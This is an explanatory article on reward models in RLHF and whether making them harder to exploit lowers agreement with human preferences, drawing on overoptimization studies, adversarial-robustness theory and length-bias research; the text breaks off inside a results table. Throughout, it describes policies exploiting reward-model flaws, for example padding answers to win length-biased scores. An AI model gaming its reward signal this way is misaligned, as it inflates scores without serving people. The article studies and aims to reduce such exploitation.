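# Does making reward models harder to exploit cost agreement with human preferences?

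## What reward models are, how their accuracy is measured and how policies exploit them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of chatbot training in which they adjust a language model to give responses people prefer. Having people judge every response during this stage would be far too slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited set of human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and then use its scores instead. Researchers call the language model that learns from these scores the policy.

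A reward model's scores only approximate human preferences, and the policy is trained on them. If the model scores some kind of response too highly, training moves the policy towards producing it. Researchers have tried several ways to make reward models harder to exploit, but it is less clear whether the resulting models agree with people as well as ordinary ones do.

### From preference pairs to scores

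Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. A person asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the president may have changed since the model's last update. The person preferred the second answer.

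To get from such labels to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the reward model predicts that 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%, of people would choose the Ramaphosa answer. The Bradley-Terry loss for this pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. Here the person chose the Ramaphosa answer, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. Had they chosen the Zuma answer, it would have been −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training changes the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss over the training pairs. The clean loss is the same average over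 pairs kept out of training.

Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would have produced the same 69%, so the absolute level of a score means nothing by itself. The loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows (a gap of 3 brings it down to 0.05), so the reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that separates winners from losers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) points out that the label records which response won but not why, so a reward model may pick up length or politeness where the annotator cared about substance.

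### Preference accuracy and three test sets

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. A score gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 3, so two reward models can have the same accuracy and quite different losses. Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first public benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 pairs of responses: 358 from ordinary chat, 456 from harder chat (many written to fool automated judges), 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning, where the rejected response may be a program with a bug. One response in each pair is better for a reason someone can check. Random guessing would pick it 50% of the time, and Lambert and colleagues expect a good reward model to pick it every time.

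A year later, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Outside the ties domain, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest, so guessing gives 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. There a reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores. Reward models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop may come from having to rank the correct response above three wrong ones, since a model that won each of three independent comparisons 90% of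 the time would win all three only 73% of the time.

Both of these sets mostly test correctness. The votes of ordinary users are in a third set, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Its human-preference part has 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on 20 models, in more than 121 languages, and its accuracy figure leaves out votes for a tie. (A separate part tests correctness, with 32 sampled responses to each of 2,555 prompts.)

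In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a range of reward models on all three sets. Two 8-billion-parameter models from their own company, Skywork AI, show how far apart the figures can be.

| Test set | What decides the right answer | Guessing | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | a checkable difference in quality | 50% | 93.1 | 97.8 |
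| RewardBench 2 | mostly correctness, one response in four | 25% | 71.8 | 86.5 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human part | users' votes | 50% | 62.2 | 79.8 |

The older model scores close to the maximum on RewardBench but is mediocre at predicting human votes. Liu and colleagues also found that gains on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 do not reliably carry over to other test sets. A one-point drop on RewardBench is therefore rather indirect evidence that a hardened reward model agrees less with people, while a drop on Arena votes is direct evidence, though the votes are noisy.

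### How far people agree with one another

Human preference labels are noisy because people disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to text, labelers agreed with each other about 72% of the time, from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 85% on easy ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports agreement rates of 72.6% among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Its reward models predicted the preferences of labelers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. Agreement also depends on what is being judged. Annotators for the benchmark *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of helpfulness judgments and 86% of harmlessness judgments.

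People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

A reward model's accuracy can be somewhat higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, though that rate is often treated as a ceiling. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a practical upper bound. But suppose that on every pair 80% of people favor one response. Two random people then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a reward model that always picks the popular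 response matches a random person's vote 80% of the time. In general, if two annotators agree at a rate a, the best possible accuracy on single votes lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the best possible accuracy on their votes is about 73% if the disagreement is concentrated in evenly split pairs and about 84% if it is spread evenly over all pairs.

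The ceiling can be estimated more directly when several people have judged each pair. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences in graphic design with five raters per pair, gives two estimates. A single rater matches the panel's majority 74.1% of the time on average, and an ideal predictor that is right on every clear pair and guesses on the split ones would be right 76.7% of the time.

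A two-point loss of accuracy on human votes is a larger share of the attainable range than the same loss on RewardBench, because the usable range on human votes runs only from 50% to perhaps 80%. Small differences in accuracy can also be due to chance. On RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, the standard error is about half a point when accuracy is near 90%, and on the 358 ordinary chat pairs it is well over a point.

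### What happens when a policy optimizes the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n: sample n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. This changes no weights. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, developers update the policy itself, usually to maximize

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of the model it started from. It is zero when the two are identical, and β sets how heavily any divergence is penalized. The InstructGPT paper states that the penalty is meant to mitigate overoptimization, the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality stalls or falls. Best-of-n also moves the distribution, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

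Measuring overoptimization with people would take an enormous number of new judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in place of human judgment, and most later work has borrowed this method. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and then optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model can easily score any response, they could track the "true" quality of the policy throughout optimization.

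The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimization lowers the gold score. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. But at a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

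Random error alone can't explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but it would still raise the expected gold score. For the expected gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must violate those assumptions, for example by being large for particular kinds of response that the policy can learn to produce.

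*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a recent follow-up, links the useful amount of optimization to the amount of data. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no gain and may do harm. The paper proves an upper limit on the gain that holds however the reward model is fitted, but the proof assumes that the quality of each response is an independent random draw, which is not true of real responses. Under that assumption, a better loss function on the same comparisons cannot raise the limit, though it could help a reward model get closer to it.

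### Accuracy and exploitability

Preference accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. Exploitability is how far a policy can raise the score without improving the response, and it concerns responses that appear because they score highly. A reward model can therefore be accurate on the test set and still be easy to exploit. Suppose one response in a thousand has a trait that raises its score far above what it deserves. The trait appears in about 0.2% of random test pairs, so fixing the error could improve accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-1,000 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses, has a 63% chance of drawing at least one response with the trait, and would then select it.

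An exploitable feature is any property of responses that raises the score and that a policy can increase without improving quality. Some are as rare as this one, but others are common and do predict what people choose. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, reports that always picking the longer answer matches the human vote 59.8% of the time on the hard prompts in the Arena data, compared with 68.6% for the best automated judge tested. On pairs that differ in correctness, the same rule picks the correct answer 46% of the time. A reward model that ignores length is harder to exploit, but it loses a real, if shallow, clue to how people vote.

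Exploitability has no standard test set, because the responses that matter depend on the reward model and on how hard the policy searches. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) argues that the only known reliable measure has been how long reinforcement learning can run before quality drops, and that even this easily misses small failures. The paper adds an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker finds two responses that the reward model ranks in the opposite order from the gold model or a human judge.

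One early result suggests that a reward model's accuracy and its resistance to exploitation might improve together. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal clean loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for it. But their proxy reward models differed only in size and data, and none had been trained to be harder to exploit.

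### Hardening

Hardening is any change to a reward model's data, loss or weights meant to lower its exploitability. A KL penalty or early stopping acts on the policy, so neither counts. Nor does averaging the scores of several reward models, which leaves each of them as it was. The methods fall into three families:

- Added adversarial data. Developers look for bad responses that the reward model overrates and put them into its training set as the rejected side of new pairs.
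- Regularized losses. Developers add a term to the Bradley-Terry loss that restrains the scores, for instance by keeping them stable when the wording of a response changes and its meaning does not.
- Removal of known biases. Developers name a feature such as length in advance and change the data or the model so that the feature no longer moves the score.

Each of these requires the reward model to do something besides fit the human labels, which could make it less accurate. This can be tested by comparing two reward models built from the same language model and the same human comparisons, with only one of them hardened. If the hardening works, a policy can no longer raise the hardened model's score as far without improving its responses. Hardening has reduced accuracy if that model also ranks fewer held-out pairs the way people did, by more than chance would explain.

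## Why robust classifiers can lose accuracy

The worry that making a model harder to exploit lowers its accuracy comes from research on image classifiers. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel it after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers therefore report both standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly when an adversary may alter each image within a set limit. Robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy, because the adversary can leave an image alone.

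The usual defense is adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the permitted alteration that raises the classifier's loss the most, and the classifier then trains on the altered image with the original label. This makes the classifier more robust but can lower its standard accuracy. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The most common test lets the adversary change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 98 robust models for this test, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust model has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best ordinary model has a standard accuracy of 99.5%.

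On average, the 98 models score 12 points below that best ordinary model. Architecture accounts for some of the difference. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, they lose 7.6 points on average, with individual losses ranging from 0.1 to almost 16. Researchers disagree about whether this loss comes from robustness itself or from current training methods.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

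Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a small artificial task in which no classifier can have both kinds of accuracy. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and d + 1 features:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₂ to x₍d+1₎ each come from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

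Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier judged only on standard accuracy should therefore rely on the weak features and mostly ignore the strong one, which is right 95% of the time.

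Now suppose an adversary can shift every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. This is small compared with a weak feature's spread of 1, but the adversary shifts all 10,000 weak features in the same direction, away from the true label. Averaging cancels noise but not a shift that all the features share. The average now has mean −0.03y and the same standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, since a value of +1 only falls to 0.94.

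The reversal depends on the adversary's strength. If the limit were 0.015 instead of 0.06, the average would have a mean of 0.015y, 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and would still be right about 93% of the time.

No cleverer mixture of features escapes the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an adversary with ε ≥ 2η is at most

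δp / (1 − p)

The proof rests on the adversary's ability to make one kind of example look exactly like another. Take an example with label +1 whose strong feature is right. After the shift, its strong feature points to +1 while its weak features look like those of a −1 example. Some unaltered examples look just like this, namely −1 examples whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier can't tell them apart, so it gets the altered example right only as often as it gets the unaltered kind wrong. Unaltered examples with a wrong strong feature make up 1 − p of the data. A classifier that errs on at most δ of all the data can err on at most δ/(1 − p) of these. The examples that the adversary disguises in this way make up p of the data, which gives the bound. (The adversary can disguise the other 1 − p as well. Errors that would help the classifier there use up the same budget δ and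 gain less, so they don't raise the limit.)

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19%.

| Classifier, with p = 0.95 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | above 99% | below 1% |
| Any classifier at this standard accuracy | at least 99% | at most 19% |
| Any classifier at this standard accuracy | at least 96% | at most 76% |
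| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

Accepting a standard accuracy of 95% instead of 99% thus raises the attainable robust accuracy from 19% to 95%. More data would not help, because the bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that training can produce the classifiers at both ends of the table. For one common kind of linear classifier, ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both.

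### The same example as a reward model

The task carries over to reward models fairly directly. The numbers in the following illustration are invented, not measured from an actual reward model.

For each pair of responses, the label is the one people preferred. Suppose the strong feature is which response does the task better, and that this matches the human choice in 75% of pairs. The weak features are stylistic, such as which response has more headings, a warmer opening, a more confident tone or a closing summary. Each of them influences human choices slightly. Together they predict many of those choices, including in pairs where people chose the response that did the task worse.

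With p = 0.75 the bound becomes 3δ. A reward model that uses only quality has a preference accuracy of 75%, even when a policy manipulates the style. A reward model that also uses style might reach 80% on ordinary pairs, but if the policy can reverse every style feature, that model will rank at most 60% of the manipulated pairs correctly. At 85% accuracy the limit is 45%. Each extra point of accuracy lowers this limit by three points, compared with 19 points when p is 0.95.

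Hardening the 80% model would mean making it ignore style, which would lower its accuracy to 75%. It would get every pair wrong in which people chose the response that did the task worse, but it would correct some of the errors that style had caused. If real reward models behave this way, the lost accuracy should be concentrated in pairs where style determined which response people chose.

In the illustration, hardening would not lower accuracy if the style features predicted nothing beyond what quality already predicts, because the reward model could then drop them. Real style features do seem to improve prediction, and length is the best-known example.

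### Whether the loss is inherent

An artificial task shows that a tradeoff can exist, not that it exists for photographs or for text. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave a more general account, which starts from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that the adversary can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has one term in its loss for each part:

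loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max loss(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the classifier's output, and the maximum runs over all altered inputs x′ that the adversary can produce. The second term penalizes the classifier for changing its output when the input changes a little, regardless of the label, and 1/λ sets the weight of that penalty.

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered standard accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 brought robust accuracy to 50.6% and standard accuracy to 81.7%. The first increase gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy lost, compared with about one for the second. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, raising the weight across the whole range lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

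Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* that the identity doesn't prove that a tradeoff is unavoidable. It holds for every classifier and allows both parts to be small. Zhang and colleagues give an example where they can't both be small. The inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but the adversary can move any input into a neighboring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% on both measures and is therefore more robust. The example is a bit odd, though, because the other label is correct in the neighboring stripe, so the perfect classifier's correct answers there are counted as errors.

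Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real photographs are not arranged like this. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while the adversary can change each pixel by at most 0.031. In three other collections, the classes were also at least three times as far apart as the usual limit once the researchers excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images.

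When images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can have perfect standard and robust accuracy against any adversary that moves an image by less than r. It picks the class with the nearest image. If an adversary moves a picture of a cat by less than r, the nearest cat is still less than r away, and the nearest image of anything else is more than r away. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is not inherent. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the classes overlap, because any value of a weak feature can occur with either label.

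Training has so far failed to find a perfect classifier, if one exists, and Yang and colleagues blame poor generalization. Their adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for ordinary training. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to improve generalization. On photographs of house numbers, this brought the best robust method to 95.2% standard accuracy, close to the 96.7% of an ordinary network with dropout. On CIFAR-10, the harder task, the best robust method reached only 86.4%, more than seven points below the ordinary network. Poor generalization therefore explains some of the loss, but dropout recovered little of it on CIFAR-10. The existence proof is also of limited practical help, because building its classifier requires knowing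 every image that each class could contain.

Another complication is that some of the errors counted as a lack of robustness are disagreements with labels that people would no longer give the altered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the altered images that fooled their most robust CIFAR-10 model. From this small study they estimate that about 10% of altered images no longer fit their original label, and that human accuracy levels off near 90%. This is compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because an altered picture of a horse can be far from every real picture of a deer in the collection and still not look like a horse.

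Nakkiran (2019) proposed another explanation, that the classifiers are too simple. There may be a robust and accurate classifier that the method cannot represent, as when the right boundary is curved and the method only draws straight lines. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) doubt that this explains the lost accuracy of neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit even random labels.

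In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study fully flexible classifiers on two-class tasks. They compare the most accurate classifier possible with the one that has the lowest robust error, and prove that their decision boundaries are at most of order √ε apart, or of order ε if the most accurate classifier has a smooth boundary. The proof bounds this distance rather than the loss of accuracy, but both labels are almost equally likely close to the most accurate classifier's boundary, so moving it slightly should lose few correct answers.

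The theorem assumes that the data have continuous densities, which excludes the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the strong feature takes only two values. Its version for finite data requires at least on the order of (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples for inputs with d dimensions. For CIFAR-10-sized images, which have 3,072 pixel values, and the usual ε, that number has almost 7,000 digits. The theorem is good evidence that a weak adversary need not make flexible classifiers much less accurate, but it can't be used to predict how much accuracy a network will lose when trained on the data people actually have.

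By contrast, Bahmani (2025) proved in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* that any classifier's standard error plus its robust error is at least the share of inputs on which the adversary can change its answer. If every nearly optimal classifier changes its answer abruptly where there is a lot of data, robust classifiers must be less accurate. The sum of the two errors is also at least the chance that two labels drawn independently for the same input disagree.

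For human preferences this second quantity is large. The labelers for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, so on their labels the two errors of any reward model would add up to at least 27.4%. This bound applies to every reward model, so hardening doesn't cause it. But the disagreement between labelers means that the reassuring argument of Yang and colleagues fails for preference data, because when people split over a pair of responses, the same input occurs with both labels and the distance between the classes is zero.

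### Losses from limited data

Making a classifier robust can reduce its accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists, the method can represent it, and every label is correct. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with linear regression. A simplified version of their example has two features and the true rule y = 1·x₁ + 0·x₂. Suppose the training data so far contain no information about either feature. A method that picks the smallest weights that fit the data will set both weights to 0, which is wrong for x₁ but happens to be right for x₂.

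If we now add one correct example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 1, the smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½. This halves the error in the first weight, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong. If the variance of x₂ in the test data is more than three times that of x₁, the correct example increases the overall error. This can happen because the training data don't determine how to divide the weight between the two features. Adversarial training adds many such examples, and so does putting adversarial pairs into a reward model's training set.

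If this is the cause, more data should reduce the loss. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the gap between ordinary and adversarial training does shrink as the number of labelled images grows. They also tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary model first labels a large set of unlabelled images and a second model then trains adversarially on all of them. With 500,000 unlabelled images the results were:

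| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both robust methods improved on both measures with the extra images. In a fair comparison, against the ordinary model trained on the same images, adversarial training still lost 4.6 points of accuracy, down from 7.9.

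Tsipras and colleagues report a trend that is hard to reconcile with this. In their experiments, adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and began to reduce it as the number grew. They argue that a classifier with little data can't make good use of the weak features, so it loses nothing when adversarial training removes them. The two groups used different attacks and training settings, and it isn't clear which trend would hold for other tasks. Developers of reward models can hope to recover lost accuracy by collecting more comparisons if limited data causes the loss, but not if weak but predictive features do.

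The effect of robustness training on accuracy also depends on the kind of alteration. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the image, robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and standard accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Rotating a photograph of a cat doesn't change the animal it shows, and learning this is also useful for classifying ordinary photographs.

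Adversarial training can also lower robust accuracy itself. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, studied attacks that remove some of the information about an object's class without changing the class, such as covering part of the object or blurring it. In one experiment, a network had to tell water birds from land birds while an adversary darkened or brightened the bird. The adversarially trained network made more errors on the altered images than the ordinary one when trained on fewer than 200 images, but fewer errors when trained on more. Small black squares on CIFAR-10 images produced the same pattern.

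Clarysse and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier that has one informative feature and many irrelevant ones. The attack weakens the informative feature in every training example, so the feature seems to separate the classes less well. In a small sample, the classes also differ by chance in many irrelevant features, and the classifier puts more weight on those. It becomes harder to sway by altering the informative feature only because it uses that feature less, and its errors on unaltered inputs grow faster than its resistance does. Something similar could happen to a reward model if developers added a small number of adversarial pairs in which the bad response looks nearly as good as the good one.

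### Where the analogy to reward models is weak

All of these results concern an adversary that can alter an input only within a fixed limit. In the image experiments, the limit is meant to keep the alteration too small to change the right answer. Raghunathan and colleagues make this explicit by requiring the altered input to have the same distribution of labels as the original. A policy doesn't have to meet this condition when it writes a new response, which may differ in every word from anything in the reward model's training data.

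The KL penalty restricts the policy's outputs as a whole, not the distance between individual responses, so it doesn't supply the missing limit. For example, best-of-16 sampling has the same KL divergence whether the responses it selects are nearly identical to the rejected ones or completely different. Without that limit, the bounds above are hard to apply, because they all need a value for ε and a distance to measure it with. Researchers who train text models adversarially have to choose some other restriction or use none.

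The attacks also differ. An image adversary alters each test image separately to produce any wrong label. A policy is optimized only for high scores, and it can get them through a single flaw that works on many prompts. A reward model could therefore withstand small changes to nearly all of its test pairs and still be easy to exploit. It could also fail on many small changes that no policy would learn to make.

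The most serious difference is that changing a response may also change which response people prefer. Suppose people prefer a correct two-line answer to a vaguer one, and a policy then expands the vaguer answer with a worked example. People may now prefer the expanded answer, in which case the reward model should reverse its ranking. A robustness test that kept the old label would count this reversal as a failure. Worse, developers who added the pair to the training data with the old label would be training the reward model to contradict people's preferences. Its preference accuracy could then fall because the label was wrong, even if robustness and accuracy were compatible.

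If the policy had only padded the vaguer answer, the old label would still be correct. Both changes make the response longer, so length alone isn't enough to determine which label is right. The new response has to be judged, and in most experiments another model does this. Any response that model wrongly rejects goes into the hardened reward model's training data with the wrong label.

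## Removing length and other biases that predict human preferences

Researchers have studied length more than any other exploitable feature. In most datasets, people choose the longer of two responses somewhat more often, so a reward model that ignores length may predict their choices less accurately. In experiments so far, accuracy has mostly fallen by about a percentage point or less, and has sometimes risen.

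### How well length alone predicts preferences

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried the rule "pick the longer response" on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. The Stack Exchange dataset has technical questions, and upvotes determine which answer is preferred. RLCD has no human judgments; a language model wrote one response when told to be helpful and another when told to be unhelpful. Singhal and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, first in the ordinary way and then with changes to the data. The number in brackets is the correlation between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

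| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 61.5% (0.72) | 70.0% (0.55) | 80.0% (0.67) |
| Length-balanced data | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Random pairs added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80.0% (0.43) |

Picking the longer answer beats guessing by 6 to 13 points. The ordinary reward models rely on length more than this seems to justify. This is clearest on WebGPT, where the longer answer is preferred only 55.7% of the time but the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with length. Reinforcement learning exploited this reliance on length. The WebGPT policy's answers grew from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of its gain in score came from higher scores among answers of similar length.

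Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs until the longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points. On WebGPT it fell by 8.9 points, but length alone beats guessing by only 5.7, so losing the length cue probably doesn't explain the whole drop. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy by 7 points and barely changed the correlation with length.

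The other change kept every pair and added new ones, in which the losing response to a prompt is labeled better than a winning response to some other prompt. Length doesn't help identify the better response in these pairs, and may even mislead, since winning responses tend to be longer. The correlation with length halved on WebGPT and fell by about a third on the other two datasets, while accuracy rose slightly or stayed the same. A reward model can therefore depend much less on length without predicting preferences any worse, although none of these models stopped depending on it entirely.

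### What ignoring length should cost

Suppose that 30% of pairs are near ties, and that annotators pick the longer response in 70% of those. (These numbers are invented.) A reward model that breaks near ties by length gets 70% of them right. One that ignores length can only guess, so it gets 50%. The difference in overall accuracy is

0.3 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.06

or six points. If both models rank 80% of the remaining pairs correctly, their overall accuracies are 77% and 71%. Better training can't recover those six points if nothing else in the responses predicts the choice, just as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. A developer might give them up gladly, since picking the wrong response in a near tie does little harm.

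In the example, the first model uses length only to break ties. A real reward model adds its length bonus to every response, so the bonus also causes errors on some of the clear pairs, and removing it corrects them. If accuracy on the clear pairs rose from 80% to 85%, the overall drop in accuracy would shrink from 6 points to 2.5. Accuracy on those pairs would have to reach almost 89% to eliminate the drop. Whether removing the bonus lowers overall accuracy therefore depends on whether the bonus decides more pairs correctly than wrongly.

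### Separating length from quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model that gives two scores. Both come from the same internal representation of the response, through separate final layers. The training loss, slightly simplified, is

ranking loss(r_Q + r_L) + |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length) + |w_Q · w_L|

where r_Q is the quality score, r_L the length score, ρ the correlation and w the weights of each final layer. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and it applies to the sum of the two scores. The next two terms push the correlation between quality score and length towards zero and make the length score follow length as closely as possible. The last term keeps the two sets of weights perpendicular. After training, developers discard the length score and give the policy only the quality score.

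Chen and colleagues used 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The longer response won in 66% of their test pairs. Preference accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%, while one measure of rank correlation with length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Without the last term, accuracy stayed at 70.1% and the rank correlation was −0.04.

ODIN's training loss uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that the relation between length and score is curved, and they fit the curve. A small network learns to predict the reward model's score from the response's length alone. The reward model then trains on human preferences while a penalty makes its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. Training alternates between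 the two every eight steps so that the network can track the remaining length bias. In the fitted curve, the score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened.

They trained on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations and tested on 5,000. The table shows their results beside ODIN's, with accuracy before and after removing length.

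| Reward model | Share of pairs the longer response won | Accuracy on those pairs | Accuracy where the shorter won | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, Vicuna-7B | 66% | 86.8 → 82.4 | 39.3 → 45.4 | 70.1 → 69.2 |
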